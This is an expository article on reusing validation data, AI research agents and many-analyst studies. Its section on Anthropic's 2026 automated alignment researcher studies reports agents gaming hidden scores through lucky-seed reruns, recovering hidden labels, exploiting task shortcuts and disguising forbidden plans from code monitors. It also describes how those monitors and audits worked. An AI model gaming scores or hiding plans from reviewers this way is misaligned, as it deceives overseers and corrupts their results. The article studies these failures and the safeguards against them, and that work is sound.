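| Rule for accepting a change | Final improvement, points | Changes accepted per run | False improvements accepted, all runs | Overstatement of final improvement, points |
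|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 |
| Separate test at 5% each time | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 5% divided equally over all comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

REUSE accepted no false improvements, while the simplest rule accepted 75, about a fifth of the changes it accepted. Yet the simplest rule produced an equally good classifier and overstated its improvement by less than half a point, so the false improvements did little harm to the final classifier. They would do more harm in a research paper that presented each accepted change as a finding.

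In the table, REUSE accepted more changes than the rule that divides the 5% equally, and it improved three times as much. Yet REUSE's test is stricter after the first accepted change, if both methods use a 5% total and eight changes per round. Something other than a looser test, such as how the search used its separate development data, probably contributed. The experiment also covers only one dataset, and a weak model proposed the changes.

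Sun and colleagues claim that earlier methods, including that of Bertran and colleagues, don't account for the information that acceptance decisions reveal. That criticism doesn't apply to the one-bit bound, which counts every possible sequence of replies.

### When reuse is safe

Reusing a validation set is fairly safe for choosing between methods if it has thousands of items, the agents can't reach the answers, and a separate program scores every candidate on the same items. Under these conditions, agents in the studies by Bertran and Hambardzumyan searched for hours or days with little sign of overfitting. The forecasting and Quran studies found that reuse is risky with a few dozen or a few hundred items. Reuse is unsafe at any size if the agent can train on the answers.

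Reporting the reused score as a result requires more care, because an error of one or two points would matter in a published result even though it won't change the choice between methods that score 75% and 85%. The one-bit method can guarantee a margin of error, but a narrow margin requires many validation items. The earlier example would need about 110,000 items instead of 5,000 to bring the margin at the seventh improvement down to one point, or about 25,000 if accuracy is near 94%. With 5,000 items, a search that makes 1,000 queries and finds 20 improvements has a guaranteed margin of about 10 points. The actual error would probably be much smaller, but nobody could be sure of that from the validation scores alone.

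It helps to limit the number of score requests, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 study. For a result intended for publication, a held-out set is an easier safeguard. With 5,000 held-out items, the margin of error is 1.9 points, however many times the search queried the validation set. But if the pipeline then uses that score to improve the model, the held-out set becomes another validation set, and the next result needs new items.

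## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers and their hidden test data

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published two studies in 2026 in which Claude agents searched for better ways to train other models, guided by scores on data they couldn't see. In the first, from April, the agents gamed the scores even though the answers were on a remote server. The second, from August, added several protections and set aside one final test that wasn't used for any decision. Both studies came from Anthropic's fellows programme and were about alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

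### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a larger model has to learn from the labels of a small, error-prone model without picking up its mistakes. The small model stands in for people who may one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. Both were Qwen models, the small one with 0.5 billion parameters and the larger one with 4 billion. In the main task, the larger model had to judge which of two chat replies was better.

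The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on the true labels. A PGR of 1 means the student scores as well with the weak labels as with the true ones. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, gets 0, as the research group EleutherAI explains in its work on the problem. In a hypothetical example where the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one at 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

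Wen and colleagues reported that two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Their agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. A week of tuning existing methods by two people is a modest standard, and the 0.97 was measured on the same data that guided the agents' search.

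### Lucky seeds and shortcuts

Wen and colleagues removed all the true labels from the agents' workspaces, for both the training and test data. Agents could send predictions as often as they liked to a remote server, which held the labels and returned a PGR. An ordinary research pipeline can check its work on labelled training data it has set aside, but these agents' training data carried only the teacher's unreliable labels. Every check against true labels therefore went through the server and used the test set.

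Wen and colleagues write that "essentially our test set is a validation set". In the extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, and used that model to train the next generation, so chance raised the score a little more each round. The agents also recovered some of the hidden labels from the scores.

Other tricks didn't need the labels. On a mathematics task, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On a similar coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also sorted solutions by which model had probably written them, since some models were right more often than others. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the environment.

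The test data included a second portion, such as harder coding problems, meant to differ from the training data. This portion did not expose the shortcuts on mathematics and code, because the same patterns held in it. The team therefore ran the main search only on the chat task, which it considered harder to game, and saved mathematics and code for later tests.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries. Its examples are the shortcuts on mathematics and code. It doesn't mention the lucky seeds, so it is unknown how much luck contributed to the 0.97. One of the leading methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined the predictions of 16 models trained with different seeds, so it should depend less on any single lucky run.

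### A limit of about ten submissions

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of scored submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was extremely tight, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. At any limit they considered practical, the agents used their submissions more carefully and returned to the same tricks.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) also suggests, for a different kind of task, that gaming grows with the length of the search. In one experiment, agents repeatedly rewrote programs to make them faster or better at solving a problem. Agents raised their scores without improving performance on the real task in 26.4% of cases after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100.

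A limit of ten would also remove most of the feedback that made the search work. The agents had no true labels of their own, so they would have had to choose between hundreds of ideas with little evidence of which ones worked. Wen and colleagues instead recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

The team applied two of the agents' best methods to the mathematics and coding tasks. It allowed itself to adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not to change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was about twice that of the human-tuned methods. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. That method relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

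These results are better evidence for the best method than the original score of 0.97, since luck with the chat questions couldn't have carried over to mathematics. They are still open to some selection bias, because adjusting the settings gave the team another chance to pick a good score. They also show how much a method's value depends on the task, even when the pair of models is the same.

The final test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. One of the agents' methods raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This method estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct and trains the student on the corrected labels. Wen and colleagues identify it as a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, and they report no test of the 0.97 method on Claude. Anthropic's summary nevertheless calls the tested method the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's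 *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the description.

The failure is therefore weak evidence about the 0.97 method. Wen and colleagues suspect that their own test was partly to blame. The method relies on a measure of how strongly the untrained model prefers one reply to another, and they tried only one simple measure, which gave a signal too weak to correct the labels. But they also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

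### The second study's search

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gave agents the wider problem of finding training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed the published research on each failure. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, with Claude usage costing about $4 per agent-hour. In each round, an agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and submitted it for scoring. The agents shared their results and code through a forum and a leaderboard.

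Each failure had three to five public benchmarks, and the score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved:

gap closed = (trained model's score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 43% but the geometric mean is 33%. If it closes none of the gap on the third, the geometric mean is zero.

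### Plans, evaluators, accounts and monitors

Before training a model, the agent had to write a "mini-paper" describing the method, the reasoning behind it, the data and the training settings. The system froze this text before any result existed and later published it unchanged beside the score, so the agent couldn't invent a new explanation for a result it had already seen. The leaderboard also showed how many methods the agents had tried, which an ordinary preregistration can leave out. But the mini-paper included no standard that the result had to meet, and the agents wrote each new plan after seeing the scores of the earlier ones, so the search was still adaptive.

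Instead of submitting predictions, as they had in the first study, the agents submitted a trained model. A separate evaluator ran it on the benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions. The evaluator returned the overall score, the gap closed on each benchmark, and a pass or fail on general ability. This is more information than the one-bit reply that was enough to guide a search in earlier experiments.

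The evaluator passed or failed each model on three tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. It rejected a model only if its score on one of them was clearly below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell with the reported methods for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance would rarely push all ten scores in the same direction. Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't prove that ability is unchanged.

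Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't optimise. Its data belonged to a separate user account, and the operating system blocked the agents from reading it. JFC, the particle physics system, had no such restriction. The agents' briefing mentioned a held-out benchmark without naming it, and the evaluator never gave them its scores. But most of these benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web, so an agent might have found the questions elsewhere, or Claude might have seen them in training.

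The code monitors were meant to cover part of that risk. One instance of Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's program before it ran and rejected it if it used benchmark data or training material from Claude or another larger model. A second monitor compared the program with the mini-paper and rejected it if the two differed in any important way. Without this second check, an agent could have frozen one plan and run a different one. Approval applied only to the exact code reviewed, and the evaluator did not score anything else.

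The last safeguard was an audit with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user and scored the trained model's conduct from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The agents in the main experiments received no Petri scores, and Chen and colleagues did not use the audit to choose between methods.

### How the held-out benchmark became a validation set

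When each search ended, Chen and colleagues took the top three methods on the leaderboard and picked the one that did best on the held-out benchmark. They then tested that method with Petri and on larger models. The agents had never used the held-out benchmark, but the researchers had used it to choose a method, so they call it a validation set for that choice.

Suppose the three methods are equally good and each faces 200 held-out questions, about the average number in the study's benchmarks. At an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 2.8 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the three scores will on average be about 2.4 points too high. This bias is small compared with that in the first study, where agents could use the test set for every decision. But a held-out score used to pick the winner still can't serve as an unbiased final result.

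The study also reports the held-out score of the method at the top of the leaderboard. The leaderboard ranked methods by their scores on the other benchmarks, so this held-out score involved no selection. The top method beat the original model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. If training had made no difference, ten wins out of ten would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

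Chen and colleagues retrained models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals with the chosen methods, and the improvements persisted. But they measured this partly on the same held-out benchmark used to choose the methods. A method may have scored well because it happened to suit those questions, and testing it with a new model or seed doesn't rule that out. The Petri audits, which they also ran on the larger models, don't have this problem. In those audits, the chosen methods made the models safer for almost every failure and conversation length.

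In some further experiments, the Petri score was itself the target for optimisation. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is the best of many validation results, and Chen and colleagues describe no separate test of the winner.

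### Results on ten failures

These are the best results from the main searches, as reported by Chen and colleagues, along with the form that the held-out benchmark took.

| Failure | Methods tried | Gap closed by best method | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) | 44 | 96% | Choices in text adventures |
| Deception (stating something the model knows to be false) | 163 | 82% | A new dataset |
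| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material the model processes) | 151 | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks (helping with a harmful request in disguise) | 152 | 67% | A new family of disguises |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | A new kind of writing |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | Another part of one of the same benchmarks |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Other games from the same benchmark |
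| Hallucination (making claims that the source doesn't support) | 200 | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 221 | 26% | Longer conversations from a new dataset |

Some held-out benchmarks are more informative than others. For power seeking, a method that had learned the style of one collection of games would probably do well on other games from it. The test for prompt injection is harder to pass by accident, because the model has to resist hidden instructions while using tools, which the scored benchmarks didn't involve.

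Twenty-eight researchers with AI safety experience each spent up to eight hours on proposals for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents could revise theirs more than a hundred times. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

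### Reruns and the best of 150

After the searches, a monitor read the agents' full logs, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever it flagged. Of the 1,601 methods the monitor covered, 39 (2.4%) involved an attempt to cheat. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model or method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer; some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

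The true number of cheating attempts could be higher, because the study had no independent count of those the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, since Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

Rerunning a method and reporting the average is good practice, but counting only the best run is cheating. An evaluator could remove the incentive to do this by recognising repeated submissions and ranking each method by its mean score. The agents' reruns would then provide useful measurements of noise.

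That would leave a larger source of luck in place. Trying 150 slightly different methods and keeping the best has much the same effect as running one method 150 times, and no monitor will flag it because the search is supposed to work that way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their best scores too high, but don't estimate by how much. Applying the earlier calculation for 20 methods to 150 gives a rough estimate. With four benchmarks of 200 questions each, and models that improve from 50% to 80% on all of them, the best score among 150 equally good methods would overstate the gap closed by about 7 points. The real bias is probably smaller, because some methods are clearly better than others and all are tested on the same questions.

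A bias of that size can't explain the result on jailbreaks, where the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human proposal closed 10%. The agents' lead on sycophancy, 26% against 12%, is less certain. The comparison also favours the agents because the researchers trained each human proposal with three seeds, while a single lucky run could put an agent's method at the top. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average across several searches. This shows that the 82% was repeatable, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the average is taken over the best score from each search.

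The audits give another reason not to trust small differences near the top of the leaderboard. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions in the ranking:

| Position in the ranking | Deception, Petri score (lower is safer) | Prompt injection, Petri score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
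| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. The upper half may reflect fitting to the benchmarks or lucky scores, but it could also contain real improvements too small for the audit to detect. Chen and colleagues leave the question open, as they have only four methods for each of two failures.

### Learning a benchmark without seeing it

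Scores can also mislead for reasons other than luck. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on one prompt-injection benchmark instead of several. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on another, and it made the model worse on a third. The agents had not seen the test questions, but they knew which benchmark they were trying to improve, and its scores were enough to lead them to a method that worked well only there.

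A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave the same result. Each of three eight-agent teams worked on a different benchmark and improved its score there. On the benchmarks a team hadn't worked on, the average change for its winner was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the apparent progress came from models that refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. On one benchmark, the methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed an average of 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed.

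A benchmark stands in for something broader, such as resisting any hidden instruction, and hiding the questions doesn't make it a better measure of that. Physicists who blind their data with a hidden offset don't have this problem, because they measure the quantity they want to know. Scoring several different benchmarks together helps, which is why the main searches did so. The audit also helps, because it uses newly invented scenarios and doesn't share a format with any benchmark.

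A separate audit revealed differences that the benchmarks missed when Chen and colleagues forced the agents to be more original. They repeated the sycophancy search with a judge that rejected unsurprising proposals, and the new winning method scored higher on the benchmarks than the first winner. In the audit, it did worse than the first winner and was barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the more original method matched the earlier method's benchmark score and was much safer in the audit.

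### Agents with the same ideas

In both studies, agents working in parallel tended to settle on the same few approaches. Wen and colleagues sorted every idea in the first study into 11 families. Agents given no direction soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. These agents progressed much more slowly but still reached almost three times the human PGR. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point kept the ideas varied and led to the PGR of 0.97.

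In the second study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from a well-known paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This time, different starting points didn't keep the methods varied. Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks and measured the variety of their methods in bits. On this scale, 0 means that every method belongs to one family and 3 means an even spread over eight. These teams began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and every team ended near 0.4 bits, which is about the value when 92% of the methods belong to one family and the rest to another.

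The agents had several reasons to agree. They ran on the same model, read the same survey of the literature and watched the same leaderboard. Sometimes they may also have agreed because they had found the best approach. On two failures they switched to preference optimisation once it began to score better. The best human idea for reducing deception used the same basic mechanism as the agents' best method. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer whether or not someone pressured it.

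The agreement is still weak evidence that the approach is right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research agents make correlated errors because they share weights, training methods and data. Treating their results as independent can make the overall conclusion badly wrong even when no single piece of evidence is. The same concern applies to the safeguards. Claude models also served as the code monitors, the cheating monitor, the auditor and the judge, so they may miss the same flaws that another Claude model overlooked in its own work.

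Five agents with a shared forum are closer to one large research group than to the rival teams of Muon g-2, which couldn't compare results until they had finished. The sharing seems to help the search. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. But the comparison used only one run of each kind, and repeated runs of the same kind differed by more than those 6.2 points. A laboratory could keep the forum for the search and then give the winning method to a team that uses a different model and hasn't seen the leaderboard.

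### Who has repeated the studies

Anthropic had an interest in both results, since it develops the model that did the research. Wen and Kirchner also worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first. To their credit, the two teams reported the lucky seeds, the failed test on Claude Sonnet 4 and the bias in their best scores. They also released their code, along with data or benchmarks.

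No outside team appears to have repeated either study. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) cites the first study but presents two case studies of open-ended research instead of repeating Anthropic's experiment.

An outside team could repeat the first study's central result without another 800 agent-hours of work. It could take the finished 0.97 method, train the same two small models with several new seeds, and score them once on chat comparisons that nobody used in the search. It could also audit the second study's ten chosen methods with a judge from another company. The experiment on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 is harder to check because an outside team would need Anthropic's permission to use the unreleased model.

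## Many AI analysts given the same question

Anthropic's agents shared their results as they worked, whereas Muon g-2's rival teams analysed the same data separately. AI agents can also work separately, and another analysis of existing data costs only a few dollars.

Social scientists first gave many human analysts the same question. In a 2018 study, 29 teams received the same football records and tested whether referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they did, and the other nine did not. The results could differ without any team having made a mistake, because each team had to choose which other factors to adjust for and which statistical model to fit, and several choices were reasonable.

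### Five thousand analyses of three datasets

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave this kind of task to AI agents. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It then had up to an hour to clean the data, choose a method, run the analysis and decide whether the data supported the hypothesis. There were three hypotheses:

- Referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players (the football records from 2018).
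- AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer (a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems).
- People who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their political label more closely (American election surveys).

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 or one of two Qwen3 models. The researchers also varied the instructions. Some agents got a neutral request, some were told that the hypothesis was probably false, and some were told that it was probably true. Others were told to search for the analysis that most favoured the hypothesis, and a last group was told to do the same without mentioning the search in the report.

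Across 4,946 runs, agents given the same data often reached opposite conclusions. On the election surveys, the estimated effect ranged from negative to positive even among runs that passed a later audit. The differences came from ordinary choices, such as how many other factors to adjust for and whether to pool the survey years.

The agents went furthest wrong when they were instructed to. Those told to search and keep quiet about it supported the hypothesis in a larger share of runs than the sceptical agents did, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. Expectation alone misled the physicists in Feynman's story, but telling these agents what to expect had only a modest effect, as it does in studies of human analysts.

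A separate agent, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, audited the full record of each run. It rejected runs that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or left out the uncertainty. About two-thirds of the runs passed.

| Instruction to the agent | Runs the audit removed |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Hypothesis probably true | 22% |
| Search for support | 53% |
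| Search for support and don't mention it | 57% |

The audit narrowed the gap between the groups but didn't close it. The record of a run may have included the instruction to search, which a journal reviewer wouldn't see. The audit removed only 18% of the runs by Sonnet 4.5, the model it also used as the auditor, compared with 48% for one of the Qwen models. Sonnet may have done better work, but using an auditor from another company would have been a useful check for bias.

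Even a perfect audit of individual runs can't show whether a researcher ran 50 agents and published only the most convenient report. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the whole distribution of results, along with the exact prompts.

In a further test, agents received the written method of one human team from the football study and could depart from it where they saw good reason. Their estimates clustered around that team's original answer, so a detailed plan can remove much of the disagreement. Researchers could therefore check a preregistration with little effort by having several agents follow it on simulated data before anyone analyses the real data. Wherever the agents' estimates differ, the plan probably leaves a choice open.

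### Nonstandard errors

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary across new samples analyzed with the same method. Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) used the term "nonstandard error" for the variation between researchers who analyze the same sample. In their study, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about a market, which took about 27 person-years. The spread between teams was about as large as the standard error of a single team's estimate.

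In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the design with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. The data covered every trade in one large American stock fund from 2015 to 2024. Each agent worked in an isolated container, because agents in trial runs had found and copied one another's work. Each agent had to choose a measure for each of six market properties and estimate that measure's yearly trend. An agent's first analysis typically cost about $3, and the whole experiment cost $1,558.

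The interquartile range in the table is the width of the middle half of the agents' estimates.

| Property | Median trend, % per year | Interquartile range, points | Most important choice (share of variance explained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values (17%) |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values (88%) |
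| Realised spread (what a dealer keeps of that gap) | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades (14%) |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares (95%) |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values (21%) |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure (62%) |

Estimates for trading volume had the widest spread. Agents that counted dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, because dollar volume can grow while share volume falls if the price is rising. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so significance didn't help in choosing between them. Agents within each group agreed to within a fraction of a percentage point, and the overall disagreement arose because the question hadn't specified whether to measure volume in dollars or shares.

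The choices also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation and every Opus agent used a variance ratio (both test whether past price changes help predict later ones). Gao and Xiao then ran the first stage again with 35 agents on OpenAI's Codex, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. The interquartile range for volume was only 1.7 points among these agents. A researcher who used only Codex would have seen almost unanimous agreement that volume fell, even though most of the Claude agents found that it rose.

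Agents also overlooked methods that people use. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line by ordinary regression. None worked with relative changes, which 58% of teams in the human study used. The instructions may have encouraged the agents' choice by asking for an average change per year.

### Agreement by imitation

As in the human study, the agents then revised their work twice. For the first revision, two AI reviewers commented on each report. After reading the comments, 42% of agents changed a measure, but the interquartile range changed by less than 11% for every property. Agents moved away from the median slightly more often than towards it.

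Next, each agent read the five reports that the AI reviewers had rated highest. Among agents that adopted the same type of measure, the spread then fell by 80% to 99%. On market efficiency, 71% of those using autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio that the top reports used. That could have been a reasonable response to a better method, but the changes on trading volume are harder to defend, because 87% of the agents counting dollars switched to shares while 68% of those counting shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents came to agree by copying the same reports.

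In the first stage, 60 of the 150 agents counted shares. If the other 90 all counted dollars, nearly 100 would have been counting shares by the end, and the majority view on whether volume had risen or fallen would have reversed without any new data. Rival teams of agents therefore need to stay separate until their answers are final.

### Choosing the analyses before seeing the estimates

Running 150 agents is a wasteful way to find out which choices matter, since most of the agents rediscover the same few. In Gao and Xiao's main method, one agent lists every choice that an analysis involves, and another rates the options as valid, questionable or invalid and picks the statistical test. A program runs the selected combinations only after these steps are done. This resembles blinding, because nobody can reject an option for giving an unwelcome number.

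They applied the method to ten published management studies, at a median cost of $56 each. The share of analyses that kept both the published direction and statistical significance ranged from zero to 78%. In five of the ten papers, the data contradicted an explicit claim that a result was robust. The ten were not a random sample, and the ratings depend on judgement. When an OpenAI model repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten.

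Gao and Xiao soon extended this to 324 finance papers. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), agents re-estimated the papers' main claims in 62,409 ways. For claims of an effect in a stated direction, an average of 25% of the analyses found an effect in that direction with a p-value below 0.10. The agents had to rebuild the data for most of the papers, so some of the failures may be due to the agents' errors. But few teams could have attempted a check this large by hand.

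Fixed data also allow stricter blinding than any of these studies used. In the programming trial, a key holder could shuffle the labels that show which tasks allowed AI. Agents would finish their analysis programs on the shuffled data, and the key holder would then run them once on the true labels. An agent told to find support couldn't tune its method to get that result, because it wouldn't see the true labels while writing its program. It could still pick a method that finds effects in any data, but running the program on many shuffles would expose that. Gao and Xiao's agents did something similar for one of the ten studies, a randomised experiment. They redrew the random assignment many times with no effect built in, and the published method still produced on average about four-fifths of the reported effect.

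### Ten analysts who count as fewer than two

Averaging many estimates reduces error only to the extent that the errors are independent. Take *n* agents whose errors each have variance *σ*², with a correlation of *r* between any two. The variance of their average combines *n* variances with *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rσ*²:

variance of the mean = [*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rσ*²] / *n*² = (*σ*² / *n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

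Independent agents would give *σ*² / *n*. The correlated group is therefore worth

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent agents. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for repeated answers from language models. As *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, it gives an exact comparison of variances only when all the errors have the same variance.

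With 10 agents and an illustrative correlation of *r* = 0.6, the effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 / *r*, which is 1.67 here.

This is easy to miss because the agents' answers are close together. If each agent's typical error is 1 unit, all ten share much of that error, so their answers differ from one another by only about √(1 − 0.6) = 0.63 units. Someone who assumed the answers were independent would calculate the average's uncertainty as 0.63 / √10, or 0.2 units. The real uncertainty is √0.64, or 0.8 units, four times as large.

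Several studies have measured how similar language models' errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

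The formula needs a correlation, so an agreement rate can't go into it. Kim and colleagues did measure a correlation in another task, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. But Kim and colleagues counted any difference from a human rating as an error, so a careless human rating would make all the models look wrong together.

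*SynthAVE* (2026) measured the correlation among 21 AI judges that checked labels for online products. It averaged 0.36 overall, 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. This table applies the formula to those figures:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 10 agents | Effective number, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 100 |
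| 0.34 (different families in *SynthAVE*) | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.53 (same family in *SynthAVE*) | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.60 (illustrative) | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Mixing model families helps, but ten agents from different companies are still equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar result for nine judges from seven families, and the panel did not clearly beat the best single judge on any dataset. The panel of 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did beat every individual judge, so a correlated panel can still be useful.

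A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

How often two models make the same mistake can depend heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer to hard science questions that at least one of them got wrong. Across four pairs, the share ranged from 2% to 47%. A laboratory could therefore test possible rivals on questions with known answers and choose two that rarely give the same wrong answer.

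All these figures come from short questions and ratings. Errors in a long analysis might be less correlated, because agents have more chances to diverge, or more correlated, because every agent may choose the same method. A laboratory could measure the correlation between its agents' errors by giving them simulated datasets with known answers.

### A rival team that starts from the question alone

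In the studies of fixed data, somebody had already chosen the question and collected the data. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, gave agents much less to start from. The team took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors graded the result. Since the findings weren't online or in any training data, the agent couldn't look them up or remember them.

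One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could use subagents and AI reviewers. It had six days, $3,000 of Claude usage, rented processors and full web access.

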